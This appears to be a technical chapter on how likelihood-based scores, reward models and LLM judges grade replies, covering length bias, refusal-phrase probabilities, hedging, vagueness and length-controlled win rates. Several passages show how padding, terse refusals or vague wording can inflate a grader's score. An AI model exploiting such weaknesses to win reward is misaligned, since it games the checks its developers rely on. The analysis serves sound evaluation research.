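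BARTScore can also work in the other direction, computing the likelihood of a human-written reference answer given the reply. The scored text is then the same for every reply, so the sum and the mean always give the same ranking. A one-line refusal should score badly because it does little to make the reference answer more predictable. Padding a reply no longer adds terms to the sum. However, a good answer may also score badly if it differs from the reference.

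Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested a grader that falls between the sum and a reading of the first few words. It multiplies each log-probability by a weight that shrinks along the reply:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} 0.93^{\,i-1}\,\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

In a long reply, the first ten tokens have about half the total weight and the first 64 have 99 per cent. If every token in the invented example has the average log-probability of its part of the reply, the refusal scores −2.8, the direct answer −10.8 and the answer with a stock caveat −11.0. The shrinking weights almost remove the sum's penalty for a closing caveat, but the short refusal still scores much higher than either answer. They also mean that a wrong dose in the last sentence of a long answer would hardly change the score.

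### Grading by the likelihood of a verdict

G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues introduced in 2023, puts the reply in the prompt and asks a language model to rate it. The score is the average of the possible ratings *s*, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\sum_s s\,p(s).$$

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to ratings of 3, 4 and 5, the score is 4.2. GPT-4 did not provide token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 ratings from it and used their frequencies instead. The formula does not include the probabilities of the reply's tokens, so length does not directly affect the score, although the judge may still rate longer replies higher.

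Fractional scores also avoid ties, which can lower a grader's measured accuracy. RMGAP tests graders on 1,097 tasks, each with four replies in different styles. Zhou and Li wrote four prompts for each task so that each reply would be the best response to one of them. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rated replies with whole numbers from 1 to 10, it chose the right reply in only 43.8 per cent of pairs, which is worse than guessing. A pair counted as correct only if the right reply scored strictly higher, so ties probably explain much of the poor result.

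The same model reached 66.8 per cent when Zhou and Li asked it whether each reply was good and used the mean log-probability of the answer "YES" as the score. Averaging causes no length bias here, because every score is divided by the same number, the length of "YES". The model reached 61.3 per cent with the shrinking-weight score, which uses the likelihood of the reply itself. The two methods use different prompts, so the gap may not be due to the scoring rule alone, but it does favour scoring a verdict over scoring the reply.

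### DPO models as graders

A model trained with DPO can also grade replies, because DPO treats a reply's summed log-ratio as a measure of its reward. A program compares two replies by picking the one with the higher log-ratio. Zhou and Li sum the log-ratios over tokens without dividing by length.

The two DPO graders did little better than chance. Tülu 3 8B chose the right reply in 55.4 per cent of pairs and Zephyr 7B in 54.5 per cent. A conventional reward model from the Tülu 3 family reached 62.7 per cent, and the best grader in the test reached 70.0 per cent.

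Tülu's weakness could be partly because its developers trained it with averaged log-ratios, while Zhou and Li scored it with summed ones. The tersest replies in RMGAP average 528 tokens and the most verbose 1,117. If a terse reply had a log-ratio of 0.015 per token and a verbose one 0.010, the mean would favour the terse reply, but the sum would favour the verbose one, by 11.2 to 7.9. However, Zephyr did no better, and its developers used ordinary DPO, which sums log-ratios, so the mismatch cannot be the whole explanation.

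A grader cannot do well on RMGAP by length alone. Each of the four replies is the right one for a different prompt, so a grader that always ranked them from longest to shortest would get exactly half of the pairs right and pick the best reply a quarter of the time. It would also give the same ranking for any wording of the prompt. The DPO graders showed a weaker version of this pattern. They picked the best reply only 31.1 and 29.9 per cent of the time, but they ranked all four replies identically for three wordings of the same prompt in 58.8 and 55.9 per cent of cases, close to the highest figure for any grader, 60.4 per cent.

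The pattern suggests that the DPO graders partly ranked replies by something unrelated to the prompt. Length is a plausible explanation, because a summed log-ratio has twice as many terms for a verbose reply, but a fixed preference for certain formatting would produce the same pattern. The results also don't measure how the graders score refusals, because RMGAP's safety prompts are all harmless and Zhou and Li discarded any case where a reply contained a stock refusal phrase.

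### Grading without the reference model

RewardBench, an older test of graders, does include refusals. Each prompt comes with one chosen and one rejected reply (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*). Of the 740 prompts in its safety section, 490 should be refused and 250 should be answered because they are harmless requests that contain alarming words.

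Lambert and colleagues graded these pairs with 14 DPO models, with and without the reference model. Removing the reference model lowered scores on the safety section by 9.8 to 48.7 points. The table shows the change for four of the models.

| Change without the reference model, in points | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
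| Tülu 2 13B | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | −11.5 | −15.9 | −9.8 | +5.4 |

The safety column is not clear evidence that plain likelihood is biased for or against refusals, because a score without a reference model can be a sum or a mean. Lambert and colleagues mention that several kinds of normalization are possible, but do not specify whether these figures are sums or means.

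An invented example shows why the missing detail matters. Suppose a refusal has 7 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.50 under the reference model, and an answer has 100 tokens with an average of −0.20. For a harmful request, training changes the averages to −0.30 for the refusal and −0.25 for the answer. For a harmless request, it changes them to −0.70 for the refusal and −0.15 for the answer.

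| Score | Harmful request, refusal | Harmful request, answer | Harmless request, refusal | Harmless request, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, summed | 1.4 | −5.0 | −1.4 | 5.0 |
| Log-ratio, mean | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.20 | 0.05 |
| Log-likelihood, summed | −2.1 | −25 | −4.9 | −15 |
| Log-likelihood, mean | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.70 | −0.15 |

With the reference model, the correct reply scores higher each time on both the sum and the mean. Without it, the refusal scores higher on the sum for both requests, and the answer scores higher on the mean for both. On RewardBench's safety prompts, a grader that always chose the refusal would be right 66 per cent of the time, and one that always chose the answer 34 per cent.

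The published scores are weak evidence of which error occurred. Lambert and colleagues list ordinary safety scores for 11 of the 14 models elsewhere in the paper. Subtracting the drops from those scores leaves between 34 and 47 per cent. Scores below 50 per cent suggest that, without the reference model, the graders tended to prefer the reply that complied. Averaging could cause this, whereas summing should favour the refusals if they were shorter. The evidence is weak because the models' overall averages differ between the two parts of the paper, so the starting scores may not match.

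Two other results concern the reference model rather than length. When Lambert and colleagues used a similar but incorrect reference model, accuracy fell to about the level of chance, so the reference must match the trained model even if the formula stays the same. The documentation for the Qwen chat models does not identify their reference model, which might explain why their chat scores rose without one. In the reasoning section, many pairs are pieces of code that differ by only a token or two, so length can hardly matter. Removing the reference changed scores in that section by between −1.6 and +13.7 points, so removing it does not always harm a grader.

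To separate the two effects, an evaluator would score the same pairs in all four ways shown in the invented example and report accuracy separately for prompts that call for a refusal and prompts that call for an answer. The script for DPO models in the public *RewardBench* repository, *run_dpo.py*, could be a starting point. The results would still apply only to models trained with a reference. The SimPO models of Meng and colleagues are meant to be scored by the mean without a reference.

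### The probability of a refusal phrase

Sampling replies and counting refusals directly measures a model's tendency to refuse, but detecting a refusal that occurs once in a thousand replies takes thousands of samples per prompt. A likelihood score can detect such a tendency with one model run per stock refusal phrase.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, a study of over-refusal, add up the probabilities of all the phrases in a list *P*:

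$$\text{refusal probability}(x) = \sum_{y \in P} p(y \mid x).$$

The phrases do not include an end-of-sequence token, so each term is a prefix probability, the probability that a reply begins with that phrase. If no phrase on the list is the start of another, the total is the probability that a reply begins with any of them.

Lu and colleagues used this score while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of toxic prompts. In the early and middle stages of training, the score reached about 10 per cent even for a request to describe how a hurricane forms. The researchers generated replies by always choosing the most probable token, so a tendency of that size might never have appeared in the text. Anyone can test the score by sampling replies instead, since about one in ten should open with a listed phrase.

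However, some phrases on the list are the opening words of others. For example, it includes both "I'm not able" and "I'm not able to provide you with", so a reply that opens with the longer phrase counts twice. The table shows the effect with invented probabilities.

| Phrase | Tokens | Probability | Log-probability | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'm not able | 4 | 0.010 | −4.61 | −1.15 |
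| I'm not able to provide you with | 8 | 0.003 | −5.81 | −0.73 |

The sum is 0.013, but the correct probability is 0.010, because every reply that opens with the longer phrase also opens with the shorter one. The error can also change during training. If the model began to follow "I'm not able" with "to provide you with" nine times out of ten instead of three, the score would rise from 0.013 to 0.019 without any increase in refusals. If a model always opened with the longer phrase, the two terms alone would add up to 2. Deleting every phrase that begins with a shorter one on the list fixes the error.

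Even a correct total is only the probability that a reply starts with one of the listed openings, and such a reply may not be a refusal. The list includes "No,", which should start the reply to someone who asks whether antibiotics cure a cold, and "It is not recommended to", which may need to start the reply to someone who asks about mixing two medicines. The list would also miss some refusals, such as "That's something I won't help with". Lu and colleagues separately measured refusals in the replies by searching for rejection words, but their account of the score includes no check against labelled replies.

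### The best phrase's mean

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, report the same summed probability alongside a length-normalized score:

$$\max_{y \in P}\; \frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{|y|},$$

where |*y*| is the number of tokens in the phrase. This score uses only the phrase with the highest mean, so it avoids double counting. Oppong and colleagues prefer it for comparing languages because, they argue, the summed probability is biased towards short phrases and the mean corrects for differences in tokenization.

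The mean has its own length bias, however, because adding predictable words, such as stock caveats, raises it. In the table above, the longer phrase has the higher mean, although fewer replies begin with it. The mean is also not the logarithm of any reply's probability. Converting the longer phrase's mean of −0.73 back from a logarithm gives 0.48, which is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, not the rate at which the model refuses. Only 1 per cent of replies open with either phrase.

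Oppong and colleagues tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmful prompts in four African languages. They used literal translations and versions that native speakers had adapted to local culture. The results below are for the literal translations.

| Language | Summed refusal probability | Best phrase's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.18% | −1.28 |
| Hausa | 3.57% | −1.56 |
| Swahili | 0.22% | −1.74 |
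| Twi | 0.23% | −2.51 |

Amharic has the lowest refusal probability but the highest mean. The two scores can also change in opposite directions. In Swahili, cultural adaptation raised the refusal probability from 0.22 to 0.24 per cent but lowered the mean from −1.742 to −1.757. Both differences are very small, so neither is good evidence that adaptation changed the models' behaviour.

Differences in token counts may explain part of the disagreement over Amharic. Oppong and colleagues note that Amharic splits into more tokens than English. Suppose two phrases in different languages both have a probability of 0.002. If one has 3 tokens and the other has 10, their mean log-probabilities per token are −2.07 and −0.62, even though the model is equally likely to begin a reply with either. Averaging over tokens can therefore make equally likely phrases score differently across languages. Dividing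 by bytes would not fix this, because an Amharic character takes three bytes and most letters in the other three languages take one. The phrases themselves also differ between languages, so token counts are not the only possible cause.

The summed probability has no such divisor, but it depends on how well each language's list covers the ways a model refuses. Across the four languages, it averaged 1.05 per cent for literal prompts and 1.15 per cent for adapted ones. Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models fail to begin a refusal in more than 98.8 per cent of cases. That conclusion holds only for the standard phrases on their lists. They partly acknowledge this limit, noting that the score misses refusals in an unexpected language.

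An example from Oppong and colleagues shows how the list could miss a refusal. When a user asked in Swahili for help opening a fake bank account, Llama's reply began "Sina uwezo wa kufungua akaunti", roughly "I am not able to open an account". Native speakers judged that the reply showed concern for safety. The paper's example of a Swahili phrase on the list is "Samahani", an apology. If the list contained only apologies, it would have missed this reply.

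Factors other than willingness to comply can also lower the score. In these languages, the models often repeated themselves, switched to another language or produced corrupted text, and Oppong and colleagues accept that this may have lowered the mean. They therefore treat the score as a supplement to their analysis of the models' internal representations.

### The first few tokens

In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a study of how training examples affect refusals, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) use a simpler score, the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct will begin its reply with "I can't". They add the probabilities of two versions of the phrase, one with a straight apostrophe and one with a curly one. No reply can begin with both, so nothing is counted twice. Each version has three tokens, so dividing the score by the number of tokens would not change the ranking of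 any prompts.

They also checked the score against labelled replies. The model answered 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful. A language model then labelled each full reply as a refusal or not, using definitions that covered several kinds of each. On 100 replies, its labels agreed closely with a human reviewer's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.934, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model refused 3,516 of the prompts, and "I can't" accounted for about 88 per cent of the refusals.

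On a balanced sample, the score had an AUROC of 0.764, which means that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered prompt about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The score is therefore informative, but using it to classify individual prompts would produce many errors.

An AUROC of 0.764 is surprisingly low for a phrase that opens so many refusals. Habibi and colleagues also note that the log-probabilities are low even for prompts that the model refuses. They base this on a regression that predicts the score, in which the best cut-off between refusals and other replies was about −28. If the raw scores were that low, the model would have given "I can't" a probability of about one in a trillion, yet it regularly began refusals that way. The regression's predictions may be on a different scale from the raw scores, or the prompts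 may have been formatted differently for generation and scoring, for example if the scored version lacked the marker that opens the model's turn. A developer can rule out a formatting difference by generating a refusal, always choosing the most probable token, and then scoring its opening. Each token of that opening should rank first at its position.

Even with better formatting, scoring only the opening misses a refusal that starts with sympathy and declines in the second sentence. If a model reasons before it replies, the opening also depends on that reasoning, so the developer has to sample several chains of reasoning, score the opening phrase after each one and average the probabilities.

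### Checking a score against labelled refusals

A developer should compare all three scores with refusals in sampled replies before relying on any of them. A reasonable test would take 500 prompts, including harmful requests, harmless requests with alarming words and ordinary questions, and sample 20 replies to each prompt. Sampling should use the model's unmodified probabilities (a temperature of 1), because other settings change how often each opening appears. People or a checked judge should then label the full replies without using the phrase list, separating refusals from hedged answers.

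The summed score predicts how often the model will refuse, so the developer can compare it with the actual refusal rate. Among prompts with a score near 0.10, about 10 per cent of replies should be refusals. The two rates can match even when the list of phrases is flawed, because errors can cancel. Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are refusals, and 80 of those begin with a listed phrase, but so do 20 answers. The predicted and actual rates would both be 10 per cent, although the list misses a fifth of the refusals and a fifth of the replies it catches are answers. The developer should therefore report both kinds of error, add or remove phrases to reduce them, and test the revised list on new prompts.

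The mean does not predict a rate, so the developer can check only how well it ranks prompts, for example with the AUROC. The same measure works for the summed score and the opening tokens, so the developer can compare all three directly. The developer should compute it within each language as well as across languages. If the mean ranks prompts well within Amharic and within Hausa but badly when the two are mixed, the developer can use it to compare prompts in one language, but not to judge which language gets more refusals.

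## Judges that write a verdict

A judge reads one or two replies in its prompt, then writes a rating or names the better reply. As with G-Eval, the score doesn't use the probabilities of the replies' tokens, so there are no reply likelihoods to sum or average.

A judge can still favour long or short replies, because it learned what a good reply looks like from text and labels in which length and quality often went together. The break-even rule predicts how a stock caveat will change a mean likelihood, but it can't predict this learned bias. Two judges given the same prompt may have opposite biases, so a developer has to test each judge to find out which length it favours.

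### Padded replies

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (April 2026) tested five judges on 50 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts, so the right verdict was a tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer reply minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for a judge with no preference.

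| Judge | Score | Net verdicts for the longer reply, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | −6 |

The two negative scores are weak evidence because there are only 50 pairs. A judge that picked a side at random every time would score zero on average, with a standard error of 0.14. Claude's −0.12 is within that range, although frequent ties would narrow it. The scores for Llama and Gemini Pro are far outside it.

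Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding and was also one of the judges. The two Gemini models may have favoured the added text for its style rather than its length, though this can't explain the result for Llama, which had the highest score. Padding written by people or by a different model might produce different scores.

Soumik used a second set of 25 pairs to check whether the judges could recognise useful length. Each pair contained a full answer and the same answer cut to about 40 per cent of its length. All five judges chose the full answer in 88 to 100 per cent of cases, so GPT-4o and Claude were not simply averse to long text. Soumik also tried several remedies, such as asking the judge to reason step by step or running each comparison in both orders, but none reduced the preference for length in every judge.

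These results qualify an earlier finding that judges generally prefer verbose text. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) first had GPT-4 compare replies to three creative writing prompts, all written by the same small model. When the lengths differed a lot, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer reply. But the longer replies may have been better, so the researchers also tested judges on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between pairs of replies. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer reply and often disagreed with those who had chosen the shorter one. On a measure that is zero when a judge agrees equally often in both cases, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

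The 2023 and 2026 scores measure different things. Saito and colleagues measured how far a judge departed from human choices between ordinary replies, whereas Soumik measured how it responded to deliberate padding. GPT-4o's near-neutral score therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had removed a bias present in GPT-4. GPT-4 had already resisted one kind of padding in 2023. In a test cited by Saito and colleagues, other researchers padded lists by repeating their items, which fooled GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model more than 90 per cent of the time, but GPT-4 less than 10 per cent.

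The kind of padding matters. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) joined three copies of each GPT-4 reply and had a GPT-4 judge compare the result with an ordinary GPT-4 reply. The tripled replies won less than half the time. Verbatim repetition should raise a reply's mean log-likelihood, so the judge's preference and that score would move in opposite directions here.

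### The length-controlled win rate

A developer can estimate the effect of length on a judge's verdicts and subtract it, instead of looking for an unbiased judge. The best-known method is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) designed for AlpacaEval in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. Meng and colleagues used AlpacaEval to compare SimPO with DPO. For each instruction, AlpacaEval's judge gives a probability that the model's reply is better than the reply from the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

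The regression behind the length-controlled rate models the judge's preference as

$$q = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right),$$

where *σ* is the same function as in the DPO loss. The first term, *θ*, is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. In the second, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the model's and the baseline's replies, *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and *φ* is the effect of length on the judge. The function tanh keeps the length feature between −1 and 1, so each additional word matters less than the last. The third term covers the instruction: $\gamma_x$ measures its difficulty and *ψ* how strongly this model's results depend on that difficulty.

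The calculation has three steps. The program estimates the difficulty of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard together. It then fits *θ*, *φ* and *ψ* to the judge's verdicts on one model at a time, so that adding a model doesn't change the scores of the others. Finally, it sets the length term to zero and averages the remaining predictions:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \times \text{average of } \sigma(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x).$$

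Here is an invented example with three instructions, *θ* = −0.4 and *φ* = 1.

| Length difference, in units of *s* | Length term | Instruction term | Predicted win rate | Without the length term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.76 | 0.5 | 70.3% | 52.5% |
| +2 | 0.96 | −0.5 | 51.6% | 28.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Average | | | 54.0% | 40.5% |

The model appears to beat the baseline until the correction removes the advantage of its longer replies.

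The correction made AlpacaEval harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its own ordinary replies ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent. The length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent.

It also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Agreement with Chatbot Arena also doesn't prove that a score is free of length bias, since the voters may favour long replies too. Dubois and colleagues tested the method only on AlpacaEval, with fairly simple English instructions and one judge prompt.

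### The effect on a short refusal

The regression estimates *φ* from a model's own replies, by checking whether the model does better where its replies are longer relative to the baseline's. This doesn't show why a short reply lost. If the model's shortest replies are refusals, the regression will attribute their losses to length and remove those losses.

In this example, a model answers 80 out of 100 questions at the same length as the baseline, wins half of those comparisons, and refuses the other 20 questions. The table leaves out the instruction term and assumes that nothing restrains *φ*.

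| The 20 refusals | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| One line each, and the judge prefers them 5% of the time | 41% | about 50% |
| One line each, and the judge prefers them 95% of the time | 59% | about 50% |
| As long as the baseline's replies, preferred 5% of the time | 41% | 41% |

In the first row, the model loses almost nothing for refusing a fifth of the questions. The second row could occur with harmful requests that the baseline answers, where the correction removes credit the model deserves. The third row has as many refusals as the first, and the judge rates them just as poorly, but they are long enough to count in full. A length-controlled win rate can therefore favour a model that refuses in one line over one that gives its reasons.

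Dubois and colleagues tested a related weakness by cutting GPT-4's replies to a few characters, except where a reply was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting replies had a raw win rate of 3.7 per cent but a length-controlled rate of 25.9 per cent. The published method guards against this with a penalty that keeps *φ* small, which reduced the length-controlled rate to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the raw rate. A model that sometimes refuses in one line would show a similar pattern of very short losing replies among competitive long ones, although the size of the effect would depend on how often it refused. Anyone reporting length-controlled win rates can avoid the problem by also reporting the refusal rate.

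### When the extra length is useful

The same ambiguity affects good long answers. If a model wins on certain questions because it added a necessary warning or a worked example, the regression may attribute the win to length.

Hu and colleagues argue that judges mostly reward the additional information in long replies rather than length itself. Instead of using the regression, their method, AdapAlpaca, compares the model's reply with a reference answer of similar length. They had GPT-4 write five reference answers to every AlpacaEval instruction, one for each 200-word band up to 1,000 words, and AdapAlpaca uses the one from the same band as the model's reply.

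They then compared judges with people on three kinds of GPT-4 reply: concise replies, detailed replies, and replies written with a prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic. All figures are win rates in per cent.

| GPT-4's replies | People, ordinary baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
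| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

With matched references, the judge's verdicts came within about one point of people's. The length-controlled rate differed from people's verdicts on the ordinary baseline by up to 24 points, and Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to the regression. The people were choosing between replies of different lengths, but the length-controlled rate estimates what would happen if the lengths were equal. Their verdicts on the matched references are closer to what it tries to predict. Measured against those, its errors shrink to 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points. The remaining error is largest for the third kind of reply, where the correction seems to have removed some real quality along with the length. (The match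 is still imperfect, because AdapAlpaca changes the length of the reference, not that of the model's reply.)

Length matching has problems of its own. A reference stretched to 900 words may be worse than one of natural length, which would make any verbose model compared with it look better. AdapAlpaca's length bands are also too wide for refusals. A five-word refusal and a 190-word answer both fall in the lowest band, so they would count as matched.

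The two methods can also suit different decisions. A developer who wants to know which of two models gives better content in a fixed space would want to compare replies of equal length. But when a developer is choosing a model for users, they will see its replies at their actual length, and if the people in Hu and colleagues' study are typical, they would much prefer detailed replies to concise ones.

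For questions with a short and obvious answer, the developer can measure excess length without a judge. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) provides 304 prompts that can be answered in a few words or a single line of code, along with the shortest sufficient reply to each. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters its reply has beyond that minimum. Across 76 models, the median excess varied by a factor of about ten. By design, the score doesn't measure correctness, so it can't be used alone. If the sufficient answer is "Canberra", the refusal "I can't help with that." exceeds it by only 15 characters and would be scored as concise.

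### Words of doubt

In tests that add only a few words of doubt to a reply, judges have preferred the version without them, although a judge that prefers length might be expected to favour the longer, hedged reply.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER. One part contains 2,000 answers to factual questions, each with a reference answer. GPT-4o inserted common expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", or of confidence, such as "very confidently". Human annotators then checked the wording and whether each answer was correct. The judge had to decide only whether the answer was correct, which the added phrase did not affect.

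The table shows how often two of the judges accepted GPT-4's answers as correct.

| Judge | Right answers, plain | Right answers, with doubt | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, with doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |

The smaller model accepted barely half of the right answers once they expressed doubt. On another model's answers the drop was smaller, from 92.4 to 66.6 per cent. Both judges also rejected more wrong answers when these were hedged, which raised their accuracy on wrong answers but came from the same tendency to reject anything that sounds unsure. Much of this is not visible in the larger model's overall accuracy, which fell only from about 90.6 to 89.4 per cent across all 1,000 answers.

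Expressions of confidence had a smaller effect, also mostly negative. Across the five judges in the study, larger models were less sensitive to both kinds of phrase. People judging the same kind of material went by whether the answer was correct. In a separate comparison between a stronger and a weaker model, adding expressions of doubt to the stronger model's replies switched more than 30 per cent of the judges' preferences to the weaker model. All five judges are now old models, and a current one may do better.

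EMBER's result is easiest to interpret because the judge had a narrow task. In open-ended grading, a judge can reasonably mark down a hedge. One of the benchmark's examples converts five seconds to milliseconds and adds that the writer is not completely certain, which makes the reply less useful even when the number is right. Marking down justified doubt would be a mistake, because training on such verdicts would teach a model to hide its doubt.

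### Vague answers

A reply can also avoid commitment without using hedging words. "Exercise supports health and enhances well-being" contains no hedge, but it is much less informative than a sentence about blood pressure or diabetes. Researchers who count hedging words will miss this kind of vagueness.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested how reward models and judges respond to vagueness and four other features, including length. For vagueness, they used 100 research questions, mostly about language technology, where specific answers are clearly better. A model rewrote an ordinary answer to be vaguer, then rewrote the vague version to be specific again. They compared the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so that any general effect of rewriting would apply to both. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

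Two measures describe the results: how often a judge chooses the vague version, and how often its choice conflicts with the human majority's. Both are necessary. If a judge and the human majority each chose the vague version half the time, but never on the same pairs, their rates would be identical even though they disagreed on every pair.

Four reward models conflicted with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs, which is worse than chance. Three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose vague replies more often than people did, and their choices differed most from people's on vagueness and length. The reward models were all trained on the Skywork collection, which may explain why they shared this fault, but the judges were not trained in the same way.

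Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements escape criticism because they are hard to prove wrong. This fits EMBER's result, although the studies used different judges. Saying "I'm not sure, but it was 1953" draws attention to a possible error, while a broad statement gives the judge nothing to check. If a developer used such a judge to label preference pairs, the resulting model could express less doubt and make fewer definite claims.

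The researchers retrained the reward models with added pairs in which the version with the exaggerated feature was labelled as worse. This reduced conflict with human choices from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, averaged over all five features, with little change in general performance.

### Longer refusals

A judge biased towards length might give refusals with longer explanations better safety scores. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026), a paper on why models lose the ability to refuse, checked for this bias in 998 refusals from versions of Llama 3 8B trained on three kinds of reply to harmful requests. A judge scored each refusal from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful).

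| Training replies | Refusals | Average words | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed stock sentence | 315 | 17 | 1.09 |
| Replies from an existing chat model | 331 | 26 | 1.05 |
| Explanations of why the request is harmful | 352 | 71 | 1.09 |

Refusals four times as long did no better. Across the whole set, longer refusals had slightly worse scores (a correlation of 0.21). In a further test, the judge scored a terse refusal and a padded one for each request, and gave both the safest score.

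The test had little room to show a benefit, since 96.3 per cent of the refusals already had the best possible score. The scoring instructions give a 1 to any reply that declines, so a judge that follows them scores a curt refusal the same as a considerate one. The models could also write no more than 100 tokens. Zhang and colleagues' result is good evidence that padding doesn't inflate this kind of safety score, but a judge asked to pick the better of two refusals might still prefer the longer one.

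### What clinicians preferred

Developers usually validate a judge by its agreement with people, which assumes that people's choices are the right standard. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, August 2026) questioned that assumption for medicine. More than 736 clinicians in at least 28 countries made 26,804 choices between replies from 13 models, without knowing which model had written which reply. They also rated replies from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness.

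The replies that clinicians preferred were longer on average than the ones they rejected. But clinicians gave a failing score for harmlessness to 49.7 per cent of long replies, compared with 22.6 per cent of short ones. This doesn't show that length made replies dangerous, because long replies may have been more common for difficult cases, and failures were also more frequent when the question was long.

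The paper's title overstates its evidence about individual choices. In 5,168 comparisons with full ratings, the preferred reply was safer than the rejected one in about 54 per cent, equally safe in about 42 per cent and less safe in 4 per cent. When clinicians saw a difference in safety, they nearly always chose the safer reply. The ties are a more serious problem, because something other than safety decided them.

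To find out what that was, Elhassan and colleagues predicted the clinicians' choices from three sets of features. They measured the fit with a statistic that is 0 for chance-level prediction and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Features | Fit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusing, or referring the patient elsewhere | 0.0002 |
| All of them | 0.731 |

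The second row combines length with the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness, and an incomplete answer can be a real medical fault, so the row doesn't measure length bias. The paper doesn't report how well length alone predicts the choices.

The figure for refusals is surprisingly low, even allowing for their rarity. If one reply refused in 2 per cent of the comparisons and always lost, refusals alone would give a fit of about 0.02, a hundred times the reported value. Either clinicians hardly penalised refusals or very few of these comparisons contained one. Elhassan and colleagues identified refusals with simple text rules, which could have missed some. Their results concern human raters, but a judge trained or selected to imitate those raters could also prefer longer replies.

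### A test with matched pairs

A developer can measure how hedging, refusal and length each affect a judge's verdict by building pairs of answers that differ in only one of them.

| Pair | What the verdict measures |
|---|---|
| An answer with a caveat, against the same answer with a neutral sentence of equal length | Response to hedging |
| An answer with the neutral sentence, against the answer alone | Response to length |
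| A refusal with reasons, against an equally long answer to a harmless request | Tolerance of needless refusals |
| A refusal with reasons, against an equally long answer to a harmful request | Support for justified refusals |
| A refusal with reasons, against a one-line refusal of the same request | Response to length among refusals |

For the earlier question about ibuprofen and paracetamol, the caveat could be "though it may not suit you if you have kidney trouble", and the neutral text, also eleven words, could be "and you can buy both in most pharmacies and many supermarkets". The test should include both needed and unneeded caveats and report their results separately, because a judge that rewards the first kind and penalises the second is working correctly. A third group could replace specific facts with vague ones of the same length.

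Formatting has to be identical within each pair. Soumik found that four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown to plain text with the same content (scores of +0.40 to +0.76), so comparing a bulleted answer with a refusal in plain prose would mostly measure that preference. If a model writes the variants, the developer can rewrite both sides of the pair, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, and should choose a model from a different family than the judge.

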